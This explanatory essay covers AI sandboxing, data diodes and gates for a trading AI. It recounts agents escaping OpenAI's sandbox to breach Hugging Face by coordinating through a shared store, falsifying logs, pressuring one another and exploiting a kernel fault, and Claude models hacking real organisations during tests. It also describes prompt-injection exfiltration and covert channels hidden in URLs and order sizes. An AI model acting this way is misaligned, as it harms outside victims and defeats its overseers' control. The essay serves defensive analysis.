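OpenAI had several opportunities to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although an internal team had seen agents using it in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. It failed to act on the alert of 27 June, even though responders had correctly worked out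 that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and move through the network.

Outsiders noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI-assisted monitoring system first detected it. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, they were blocked by the providers' safety filters, which could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. They instead used GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines. When they announced the intrusion on 16 July, they did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI worked that out four days later, twelve days after its agents had regained internet access, when it found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored on an outside service.

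Some of the agents also tampered with the record of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had made one command look like another, though only in small tests. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that no such attempt it had observed altered the logs its monitors see, unless the monitors use a different record. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues had called for a boundary between a confined AI and its monitors because of the risk of tampering.

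OpenAI responded by blocking ExploitGym, locking away the research model and removing Artifactory from the research sandboxes. At first it denied all outgoing network access. Its permanent rules require untrusted code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation. They also bar high-risk work from direct or indirect internet access, but allow a service that supplies stored copies of web content when a task needs it. Other research may use the same service to fetch live pages, case by case. OpenAI therefore restricted network access after the incident but did not adopt an air gap.

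OpenAI also expanded its use of AI systems that read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, which is nearly the opposite of the decision on 27 June.

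### Misconfigured and missing boundaries

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests in an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500.

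Unlike in OpenAI's case, the models did not have to break a boundary to reach the real internet, because somebody had left a route to it open. The testers had told them that the scenario was fictional and that the flag was on another machine on the network. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that, once outside, the models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. The earliest cases dated from April, and two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic called.

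With no working boundary, only the model's own judgement could keep the test from reaching a stranger's computer. CyberScoop describes how three models reacted to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and carried on. Mythos 5 also noticed the signs, but took a system date in 2026 as proof that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased model, the newest of the three, stopped. Three incidents are too few to show that newer models are safer, and it would be unwise to rely on a model's judgement alone.

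TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an article by a manager at the security company Forescout, observes that in cases like this "the instructions described one set of boundaries while the technology enforced another." An effective remedy is for someone to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before each test, and to run the test only if the attempt fails. This check would have caught an open route like the ones in Anthropic's tests, but not the faults in Artifactory, which nobody knew to try.

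Headlines tended to call all of these events escapes. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorts them by cause instead:

- containment that agents exploited, as at OpenAI;
- a misconfigured test, as at Anthropic and Irregular;
- a "host-trust handoff", a weakness that the firm Pillar Security reported in connection with the coding tool Cursor, in which the computer outside the sandbox trusts something it should not;
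- a controlled study by Anthropic, which used a honeypot (deliberate bait) and involved no real failure.

Other cases are harder to classify. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases across OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and lists Meta's agents among those that reached an outside organisation's systems. Green mentions a case in which Google's Gemini attacked some websites. Cross also cites a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. That rate, about 8%, is far above the one in Anthropic's review, but Anthropic measured something different, the share of break-ins among runs where internet access had merely been possible.

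A sandbox may also work as intended but lack the limit that matters. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, discusses a gym-booking agent whose permissions restricted which service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. The group distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what the agent may do there. A sandbox usually controls only the first. A trading firm would have the same problem if its filter let an AI contact only the exchange, because even a ruinous order would go to a permitted address.

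Incidents continued after the summer. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model when an agent contacted an outside chatbot through a supporting network service. On 18 November it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports this disclosure and a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that similar events "could easily occur in financial markets", though his actual examples all came from computer security.

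### Bad engineering or a bad idea?

Security specialists disagree about whether the fault lay in OpenAI's engineering or in sandboxing itself. Those who blame the engineering say that the agents' methods and the defences against them were already familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws old lessons from the case, such as isolating whatever executes code and monitoring the logins that machines use. It describes only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses missed warnings and weak governance.

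Several of OpenAI's decisions support these critics. It issued one login to many agents that it wanted to keep apart, and it resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over a central service. Green adds that it rebuilt the sandbox without fixing a Linux kernel fault that had been public for weeks. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel fault to escape a container and take control of the host computer. Containers are exposed to such faults because they share the host's kernel, but an update would have removed this one.

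The criticism is more convincing about the response than about prevention. A well-run company would have stopped the tests in June, or by 5 July at the latest. But agents also found several faults in Artifactory that its makers had not known about, so the operator had no fix to install. Careful engineering cannot guarantee that there will be no such faults, but it can limit what they lead to, for instance by giving the package store no internet connection.

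A real air gap would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could have downloaded the packages in advance, carried them to a disconnected store and let the agents use only those. A fault in the store could not have given the agents internet access. The agents could still have left each other notes and taken over the store, because both happened inside OpenAI's network. The research cluster would have been harder to isolate, since OpenAI ran part of it in a public cloud. Disconnecting it would have meant moving the work to machines that OpenAI physically controlled and giving up web access for tasks that needed it.

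Green doubts sandboxing because of what agents can tell one another. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Green points out that OpenAI's agents, running in separate sandboxes, left instructions in a shared store that changed what other agents did. If people's personal agents did the same through email, Slack or shared documents, the result could be a worm, an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next, even if each agent stayed in its sandbox. A filter would have only ordinary messages on a permitted channel to check, and the damage would come from what the next agent did after reading them.

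The Hugging Face attack offers some support for this. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline. Here one agent pressured another, whereas earlier writers on boxing had worried about an AI persuading a human gatekeeper. Green also cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-copying instructions, though he adds that no such worm has appeared outside the laboratory.

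Both sides largely agree that a computer with no connections is hard for an agent to escape, and Green's worm cannot reach an agent that reads no shared messages. But the agents people want to use read email, install packages and look things up. The critics of OpenAI's engineering are right that its sandbox was poor, and a better one would probably have stopped these particular agents. That is little reassurance to someone who needs a sandbox with the same kinds of connection and expects to run more capable agents in it.

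### How people carry data across air gaps

An air gap stops a network attack, but files still have to get in and out. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm built to sabotage the centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control computers had no internet connection. Most analysts think the worm arrived on a USB drive or an engineer's laptop. The security company Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, which suggests the attackers first infected firms likely to have contact with the plant. The firms' staff could then have carried the worm inside without knowing it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

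The US military had a similar experience in 2008. In 2010 William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, described it in *Foreign Affairs*. Somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Lynn attributed the code on the drive to a foreign intelligence agency. It spread unnoticed through both unclassified and classified systems, and was designed to let its makers transfer data out. The classified networks were separate from the public internet, but people moved drives between the two.

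In both cases human attackers were trying to get in, whereas a confined AI would be trying to get out. The evidence still applies because a drive can carry data both ways. The trading firm's employee carries a drive across the gap hundreds of times a year, and could bring something out on any of those trips if the AI can write to the drive and another computer opens what it wrote.

Even so, the air gap made the attackers' work much harder. Stuxnet's developers could not count on sending it instructions once it was inside the plant, so they had to program the sabotage in advance and could not easily correct a mistake. At Hugging Face, the program that OpenAI's agents had planted fetched new commands every five seconds, so the agents could try something, see the result and try again, thousands of times in a weekend. An AI behind an air gap would have to send out something that worked without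 such corrections, and wait for a person to carry it.

The US military responded to the 2008 infection by banning removable drives, which closed the channel as long as people obeyed. In February 2010 it began allowing approved drives again for essential work when people had no other way to move the data.

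## What live data access takes from a box

The trading firm's work, like the US military's, depends on outside data, but its managers could mean any of four things by "live data". They may want *fresh input*, so that the forecaster works from prices a second old instead of a day old. They may want *broad input*, such as news and company filings as well as prices. They may want the AI to have the *power to act outside* the box by placing orders, or they may want *speed of action*, so that an order reaches the exchange while the forecast is still useful. These four weaken the box to very different degrees, though they are easy to treat as one request because an ordinary internet connection supplies them all. A firm that only needs fresh prices can get them quite safely.

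### Fresh prices over a one-way link

Live data requires a permanent connection, so the firm has to give up its air gap, but it does not have to let the AI send data out. A data diode lets data travel in only one direction, according to *Data Diode*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency. A common design is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. No software on the receiving side can reverse such a link. Nor can a technician reverse it by mistake, according to *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners published in January 2026 for operators of industrial equipment.

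A factory normally points its diode outwards, so that engineers can read its data but nobody can send it commands. A confined AI needs the opposite, with data coming in and nothing going out. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, notes that a diode forces incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, which makes it much harder to attack a network and extract information by the same path. Behind an inward diode, a program like the one that OpenAI's agents planted at Hugging Face could still receive commands, but it couldn't report the results to whoever sent them.

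Most network connections need replies, if only to confirm that data has arrived, so diodes usually come with software on both sides. NIST describes this combination in its entry for *unidirectional gateway*. The software outside the box collects data from the source like any other customer. The software inside maintains a copy and answers the AI's requests as if it were the source.

Share prices suit this arrangement because exchanges already broadcast them. Nasdaq uses a protocol called MoldUDP64, which sends each packet of data once, however many listeners there are. Listeners need to send something back only when they miss a packet, which they can detect from the sequence numbers and then request from a separate server. *Mold UDP 64 Protocol Specification V 1.00* (2024), from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, describes this request, which a diode would block. The firm can put an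 ordinary receiver outside the box to request missing packets, then pass the repaired stream through the diode.

The diode may also lose packets, so the firm might send everything through it twice. Some packets will still be lost, as they are on feeds that cannot resend data. In Nasdaq's *Moss UDP Protocol Specification V 1.0*, receivers can use the packet count only to detect losses. The forecaster needs at least a count like this, because otherwise a gap in the data would look like a quiet market.

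A data diode controls only the direction of data, so a hostile file can pass through it as easily as legitimate data. The NCSC wants hardware to verify the structure of untrusted data before any software on the protected side opens it, because that software may have exploitable faults.

Even so, the diode may be safer than the firm's present arrangement. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guide to linking networks of different sensitivity, points out that anyone who moves a drive between two systems has in effect bridged the air gap, often without filtering what the drive holds. Replacing the employee's drive with a diode would give the forecaster fresher prices and one fewer way to send anything out, but it would also let outsiders send data in all day instead of once each evening. The guide warns that a permanent connection without thorough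 controls tends to undermine an air gap, and that good controls are expensive to run. For a feed of prices in a fixed format, the change still looks worthwhile.

The benefit disappears if the firm adds a second diode to send data out, such as orders. Each diode still passes data only one way, but together they let the AI communicate with the outside world in both directions. NCSC calls a similar design an "anti-pattern", in which there is one diode in each direction and software on the protected side processes untrusted content and manages the exchange.

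### Local copies of the web

Prices arrive without a request, but most web pages have to be requested, and each request sends information out of the box. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends a website the address it wants, and that websites commonly log these addresses. If an AI requested a page whose address contained the firm's share holdings, the site's owner could read the holdings in the log, even if no such page existed.

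The alternative is to have another machine collect pages in advance and let the AI search only that collection. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar, optional setting that limits ChatGPT's browsing to stored pages, so that no live request leaves the company's network. The setting also turns off several other features, including ChatGPT's agent mode. It launched for organisations in February 2026 and began reaching personal accounts in June.

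A local copy closes the outward channel only if the AI's requests do not affect what the copy contains. If the collecting machine fetches a missing page whenever the AI asks for it, the request still goes out, but from a different computer. Artifactory had this weakness in OpenAI's sandboxes.

A local copy is less current than the live web. In *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, OpenAI does not promise to refresh any particular page on a schedule, and says that new or rarely visited pages may be missing. Results also may not show when OpenAI stored the page, and a forecaster that doesn't know a news story's age can't give it less weight for being old. OpenAI recommends live search for the latest information, where an organisation permits it.

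Some systems compromise between a stored copy and the open web. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a compromise that OpenAI added to its coding agent Codex in June 2026. The agent can send live search queries but can open pages only at approved addresses. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a related check in ChatGPT. ChatGPT can open a page normally if OpenAI's own web crawler has already found it, but may not freely open an address it has just made up. The reasoning is that an address the crawler found earlier is unlikely to contain this user's secrets.

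The AI's choice among known addresses can still carry information. Suppose an attacker publishes 1,024 pages and waits for the crawler to find them all. In principle, each page the AI opens could then give the attacker ten bits, so 13 visits would be enough to send a 128-bit encryption key. The check makes leaks slower and harder to arrange. The Australian Cyber Security Centre concludes that a link handling complex data can narrow hidden channels but probably can't eliminate them, as Lampson suspected in 1973.

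### Text written by strangers

A box loses much of its ability to check incoming data when the input is broad. A price message has separate fields for the share, the price and the quantity, so a gate can reject any price that isn't a number within 20% of the previous one. NCSC recommends this "known good" approach, in which the gate passes only data with the expected structure and values. The gate can't verify that a price is genuine, but it will block any sentence. A news article has no such structure, and a rule strict enough to stop every harmful sentence would also stop most of the news.

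Harmful sentences matter because language models take their instructions as text. In a *prompt injection*, a third party plants text where an AI will read it, to make the AI follow the third party's instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card* acknowledges that web access increases this risk, since the model reads text from websites and search results as well as from the user's code.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, trace how the planted text reaches the model:

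1. The software around the model builds a list of messages, starting with the operator's instructions and the user's request.
2. The model reads the list and asks for a tool, such as a web search.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the same list.
4. The model reads the whole list again and decides what to do next.

A stranger's web page therefore ends up beside the operator's instructions, and the model has to work out which to obey. An operating system avoids the equivalent problem by giving each program its own memory. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents, including one whose developers had made security a main goal, and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text. They mention stock trading among the tasks people already give such agents.

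Someone who owns shares in a small company could publish an article about it with a line in white text on a white background telling any AI to forecast a steep rise. The trading firm's forecaster would read that line whether the article arrived through a diode, from a local copy or over an open connection, though it might well ignore the instruction. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in one benchmark. The rate rose to 5–6% when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt them. Articles are cheap to publish, so an attacker who can see how the firm trades could also try many versions.

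The damage depends on what else the AI can do. *Lockdown Mode*, an OpenAI help page, says the setting aims to block the last step of an attack, in which private data leaves. Stored pages and uploaded files can still contain injected instructions that make an answer wrong. That may be tolerable for somebody whose main concern is keeping documents secret, but a wrong answer can harm a trading firm as much as a leak would.

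One defence is to separate the AI that reads untrusted content from the AI that makes decisions. Anthropic notes that a subordinate agent can do the reading and pass on structured facts instead of the raw text. The trading firm could have one model, with no other powers, read the news and score each company from −5 to +5. A second model would receive only the scores and decide what to buy. Each score carries about 3.5 bits, too few to hold an instruction. A line planted in the news could still push a score up to +5, so the firm would also have to limit how far one score can move its holdings. Anthropic warns against trusting such a summary more than its source merely because an internal system produced it. The scores would also leave out why the news was good, which may be much of its value.

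### What an allowlist permits

To act outside the box, an AI needs an outward channel whose content it chooses. Operators usually limit such channels with an allowlist, but an allowlist can offer little protection. Anthropic learned this when an outsider reported a weakness in Claude Cowork, an office-work agent that runs on the user's computer.

Cowork ran inside a virtual machine with a short network allowlist, which had to include Anthropic's own service because Claude does not work without it. The attack began with a malicious file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to that account. Anthropic says the sandbox "worked perfectly" during the attack, since the network filter let the upload through only because the allowlist permitted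 traffic to Anthropic.

Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a set of safe destinations. It now thinks of each entry as giving the AI every function of the named service, under any account the AI can log in to. It fixed the weakness with a filter inside the virtual machine that lets a request through to Anthropic only if the request carries that machine's own temporary login. The filter had to be inside the machine because an illegitimate request looked the same as a legitimate one once it reached Anthropic's servers.

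The trading firm should read its own allowlist in the same way. If it adds its broker's address so that the AI can place orders, and the broker's service also lets customers withdraw money, borrow against their shares or create new logins, the firm has allowed those actions too. A better gate would examine each request and pass only orders for the firm's own account. The gate would need to understand the broker's message format, and somebody would have to update it when the format changes, which is more work than maintaining a list of addresses.

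Even a gate that passes only orders leaves a channel open. In its advice on Lockdown Mode, OpenAI rates actions that only read data as less risky than actions that change something, and advises against the latter unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the effect. An administrator can't confirm this for an order, because exchanges publish the price and size of many orders. If the AI may buy any number of shares from 1 to 1,000, each published order can carry about ten bits to an accomplice who knows which orders to watch. Rounding every order to the nearest hundred shares reduces this to a little over three bits and makes order sizes slightly less precise, but the firm would have to stop trading to close the channel completely.

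Allowlists are still useful. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested the company's defences by tricking an employee into giving Claude Code, its coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine work. One step told Claude to read the employee's cloud login details and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. The instruction came from an authorised user, so the model had no obvious reason to refuse. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files Claude could read and where it could send data would have reliably prevented this.

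### What each gate costs in time

The last demand, speed of action, restricts which gates a box can have. How much a delay costs depends on how quickly the information goes stale, and a simple model makes the comparison easier. Suppose a signal, such as a forecast that a share will rise, is worth V0 at the moment it appears. After a delay of t it is worth

V(t) = V0·e^(−t/τ)

where τ (tau) is the time in which the signal loses about 63% of its value. If τ is one second, about 37% of the value is left after one second and 14% after two.

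The table applies this formula to four gates. The delays and the three values of τ are round numbers chosen for illustration. The last column gives the shortest τ for which the gate preserves at least 90% of the value.

| Gate | Delay | Value left if τ is 10 microseconds | Value left if τ is 1 second | Value left if τ is 1 day | τ needed to keep 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check of an order's fields | 1 microsecond | 90.5% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 9.5 microseconds |
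| Classifier (an AI model that looks for dangerous actions) | 50 milliseconds | Almost none | 95.1% | Over 99.99% | 0.47 seconds |
| Human reviewer | 30 seconds | Almost none | Almost none | 99.97% | 4 minutes 45 seconds |
| Data carried by hand | 24 hours | Almost none | Almost none | 36.8% | 9.5 days |

For a fund whose forecasts last about a day, carrying data by hand wastes nearly two-thirds of their value, while having a person review each order wastes almost none. The fund should take its prices through a diode and keep the human gate, because it needs fresh input but doesn't need to act quickly. The laboratory that wanted to know which drug to test first could stay behind an air gap. If its answer takes a year to lose most of its value, a day's delay loses about 0.3%.

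A firm that trades on news over a few seconds can't wait for human review, but it has time to run a classifier. When τ is 10 microseconds, which is close to where high-frequency traders work, only the field check is fast enough. It can reject an order for a million shares when the limit is a thousand, but it can't assess whether the order makes sense or what the AI is trying to achieve. As τ gets shorter, the firm loses the gates that can evaluate the AI's behaviour most fully.

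Delays add up, so the fractions in the table multiply. Two classifiers in a row that each preserve 95% of a signal's value together preserve about 90%. The smooth curve also understates how much value is lost to slow gates. When several firms race for the same trade, the first may take nearly all of the profit, and the signal's value to the others immediately drops to zero.

Whether a gate is worth its delay also depends on the losses it prevents. Suppose each signal is worth $100, τ is one second, and one order in 100,000 is a disaster that costs the firm $1 million. Disasters then cost an average of $10 per order. A classifier's delay costs the firm $4.88 per signal. Anthropic's classifier for coding commands catches about 83% of the actions in which Claude oversteps and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If the trading classifier did equally well, it would prevent $8.30 of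 losses per order and cost a little over $5 in delay and wrongly blocked orders, so the firm should keep it. A human reviewer would cost nearly the whole $100 to prevent at most $10, so a sensible firm would remove that gate even if it took the danger seriously. The calculation includes only the firm's own losses and would come out differently if the firm also had to pay for harm to others.

### Approval fatigue

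The table assumes that the human reviewer checks each request carefully. Claude Code originally needed the user's permission to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests, and that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

The 93% approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests from a coding agent are probably harmless and users should approve those. We would need to know how often users caught the dangerous ones. But a person who approves 13 requests for every one they refuse gets very little practice at refusing. The problem would be worse at the trading firm, where someone who reviewed an order every 30 seconds would see 780 in a six-and-a-half-hour trading session.

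Rushing reviewers weakens this gate without making it fast enough. A tired reviewer might approve each order in two seconds instead of 30, barely reading it. If τ is one second, the firm still loses 86% of the value. If τ is a day, the time saved is worth almost nothing, so the firm has no good reason to rush the reviewer.

Anthropic also found that experienced users let Claude act without asking about twice as often as new users do, but interrupt it more often while it works. Instead of approving each action, they watch and step in when needed. This suits coding, where a developer can often undo a mistake. It works less well for trades, which the firm usually can't reverse, and it depends on the AI working slowly enough for someone to notice a problem.

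Anthropic's own remedy was the classifier from the calculation above, which takes over many of the approvals. Fatigue doesn't affect it, but it makes more errors as the number of actions grows. If an agent takes a million actions and 1,000 of them overstep, a classifier with those error rates would miss about 170 of those and block about 4,000 harmless ones. Someone then has to review the blocked actions, or the agent has to work without them.

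### Whether a tighter boundary can save time

Anthropic's experience with Claude Code suggests that a tighter box can speed up work. The company added a sandbox that let Claude read files and change those in the project folder, but denied it network access by default. Claude no longer had to ask before most actions inside the sandbox, and permission requests fell by 84%.

Suppose a task needs 25 approvals of 30 seconds each, and the sandbox reduces them to four. The delay falls from twelve and a half minutes to two. If the result's value decays exponentially with a time constant τ of ten minutes, the user keeps 82% of it instead of 29%. The tighter box is faster, and it would save this time even if it stopped no attacks. Users may also review requests more carefully when there are fewer of them.

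This works for coding because most of the job takes place inside the boundary. The agent can write and test a program for hours before anything has to leave. In trading, the valuable step crosses the boundary, because an order does nothing until it reaches the exchange. The firm could let the AI analyse prices freely inside a sandbox, but it would still need a gate for every order, and even four human approvals would take too long for a signal that lasts a second.

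The firm can instead approve limits in advance. Anthropic describes its aim as capping the *blast radius*, the most damage a system could do with the access it has. If the broker account holds $100,000, the AI can't borrow and the gate allows only ordinary share purchases, the AI can lose no more than $100,000 however badly it trades. The managers can take a week to decide whether they could bear that loss, then let automatic checks enforce the limits on each order. People still decide how much the AI can risk, but they do so before trading starts. Each time the firm adds money to the account because the AI has been doing well, the possible loss grows.

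A tight boundary can make a system less reliable. The first version of Claude Cowork ran entirely inside its virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the part that runs the model outside and kept only code execution inside. It judged the loss of security to be minimal, since the machine still controls what that code can reach. Opening the boundary slightly to improve reliability was probably reasonable.

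The virtual machine also kept out the security software that Cowork's business customers use to watch their computers. As a substitute, Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but it admits this is not the same as live monitoring. A fund that trades once a day could read the logs before its next trade, but a firm that trades every millisecond would not read them until after a loss.

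A boundary also cannot replace every check on incoming data. Once a planted instruction has steered the agent, the log may contain only an authorised request. Anthropic prefers to inspect the results of web searches and other tools before the model reads them, although this adds latency. If that inspection takes 50 milliseconds, a firm can still use a signal that lasts a second, but not one that lasts 10 microseconds. A firm trading on the fastest signals would therefore have to leave the news unchecked or do without it, and its safest choice is to trade on prices alone.

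## Why speed is worth money in high-frequency trading

A firm can profit from prices alone because closely related assets trade in different places, and news of a price change takes time to travel between them. In the best-studied case, futures on the S&P 500 trade on an exchange in Chicago. These are contracts whose value follows an index of about 500 large American companies. Shares in a fund that owns the same companies trade on exchanges in New Jersey data centres. When the futures price moves, the fund's price has to follow, but this takes a few thousandths of a second.

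### How a quote goes stale

Market makers are firms that offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. Each offer, or quote, stands until somebody accepts it or the market maker cancels it. Suppose a fund share is worth $500.00, and a market maker in New Jersey is offering to buy at $499.99 and to sell 1,000 shares at $500.01. A profitable race could then go as follows:

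1. Heavy buying in Chicago pushes the futures price up by 0.02%, so a fund share is now worth $500.10.
2. The news takes about four milliseconds to reach New Jersey. The offer to sell at $500.01 is now *stale*, meaning that it reflects an out-of-date price.
3. Firm A, firm B and the market maker all receive the news at almost the same moment. A and B each send an order to buy the 1,000 shares at $500.01, and the market maker sends a request to cancel the offer.
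4. A's order reaches the exchange first and buys all the shares. B's order arrives ten microseconds later, finds nothing to buy and expires. The market maker's request arrives last and fails.
5. Market makers post new quotes around $500.10, and A sells its shares at $500.09.

Before fees, A makes 8 cents a share, or $80. The market maker loses $90, because it sold shares worth $500.10 each for $500.01. The other $10 goes to whoever bought from A slightly below the new value. B gets nothing, although it read the news correctly and acted on it almost as fast as A.

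B's ten-microsecond delay cost it the whole $80 in the race. If the opportunity had faded smoothly, as in the decay formula with a τ of one millisecond, the same delay would have cost it 80 cents. The market maker would also have saved $90 by cancelling its quote faster, so even a firm that never chases other firms' stale quotes has to keep up with those that do.

The exchange's rules cause this sudden drop in value. An exchange normally processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. Even if A and B had identical machines and heard the news at the same instant, the exchange would have to take one order first, and the firm that sent it would get the profit. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blamed this design for the race for speed and proposed that exchanges match orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second.

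### How often firms race

Budish and colleagues studied the Chicago pair using exchange records accurate to the millisecond. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of a profitable price gap fell from 97 milliseconds to 7. Competition raised the speed a firm needed to profit from the gaps but did not make them smaller or rarer. New gaps keep appearing because the two prices move almost in step over a minute but are nearly uncorrelated over a millisecond. Budish and colleagues estimated that the gaps in this one pair were worth about $75 million a year.

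Ordinary price records show completed trades, but not the attempts that came too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used records that include both. They contain every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including the exchange's replies to failed orders and cancellations. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the data, about 2.2 billion messages on shares in the country's 350 largest listed companies. A single clock timed each message as it reached the outer edge of the exchange's network, so the researchers could tell who had arrived first.

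An event counted as a race when at least two participants went for the same quote and at least one succeeded and one failed. Their messages also had to arrive within a window too short for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. This window averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500.

For a typical share among the 100 largest companies, they found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, though the median margin was 46 microseconds and the mean was 79. These races took up only 0.043 seconds of each share's trading day but accounted for 22% of the value traded. Six firms won 82% of them. In about 4% of races, the losing message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put it behind.

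The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost the winner money, judging by the price a second later. Across the UK, however, the gains came to roughly £60 million a year. Aquilina and colleagues scaled this up using trading volumes elsewhere and estimated gains of about $4.8 billion for the world's stock markets in 2018. Their range was $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mainly on how close together messages had to be to count as a race.

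The global figure is much less certain than the London one, because it assumes that races take a similar share of trading in countries whose markets work differently. It also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, where similar races occur. The researchers put the cost at 0.0042% of the value traded, or 42 pence on every £10,000. Most savers would not notice this, but it adds up to a large sum for a few fast firms. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) still relies on the $5 billion estimate, though the data behind that estimate are more than ten years old.

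*A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026), a newer study of cryptocurrency exchanges, measured the time between the first and second steps of two-step arbitrage trades. For one common type of these trades on Binance, the most common delay fell from 70–80 milliseconds to 0–10 milliseconds. The profit per two-step trade also fell, whereas the profit per Chicago gap had held steady. Competition may therefore eventually reduce profits in some markets, but firms in this one still had to become much faster to earn the profit that remained.

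### What a gate costs in a race

The London margins give a rough idea of what a safety check would cost a fast trader. Suppose a firm adds a gate that delays its orders by d, while its rivals change nothing. It will now lose any race that it would have won by less than d. If F(d) is the share of races with a winning margin below d, the firm keeps this fraction of its wins:

1 − F(d)

The median margin was 46 microseconds, so the firm would lose half of its wins if a gate took 46 microseconds. The 90th percentile was about 200 microseconds, so the firm would lose nine in ten if the gate took that long. With a human reviewer, or a classifier that takes 50 milliseconds, it would lose all of them.

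A firm wins or loses each race outright, but its average win rate over thousands of races falls fairly smoothly as its delay grows. The decay formula roughly fits the two London figures if τ is between 66 and 87 microseconds. A one-microsecond check of an order's fields would then reduce the firm's wins by between 1% and 2%. The true loss might be somewhat higher because very narrow winning margins are the most common. Even so, a firm could afford such a check if it prevented an occasional disastrous order.

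A gate's cost also depends on whether rivals have the same gate. If every trader's orders took an extra 46 microseconds, they would arrive in the same sequence as before and the same firms would win.

A check on incoming data can add more delay than its own running time, because data arrive in bursts and packets can queue behind one another. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, analysed more than a year of data from the Chicago exchange group CME on futures that track the Nasdaq-100, another American share index. During a burst, the exchange sends at most one packet about every 7.5 microseconds, so a receiver that handles each packet faster than that never builds up a queue. One fast receiver in the study took about one microsecond to update its record of current quotes, which would leave time for a short check before the next packet arrived.

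A slower receiver falls further behind with every packet in the burst. Maciejewski simulated receivers using the real arrival times. When each packet took 16 microseconds to process, the slowest 1% of packets took at least about 32 microseconds, including the wait. When processing took 32 microseconds, the slowest 1% took at least four times as long. Thorough inspection therefore causes the longest delays when many quotes are changing at once. Spreading the work across several processors removes much of the queue, but the inspection still takes time.

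### What firms buy to get ahead

No link between Chicago and New Jersey can be faster than light. CME's data centre in Aurora, outside Chicago, is about 1,180 kilometres in a straight line from Nasdaq's in Carteret, New Jersey. Light travels 299,792 kilometres a second in a vacuum, so the shortest possible delay is

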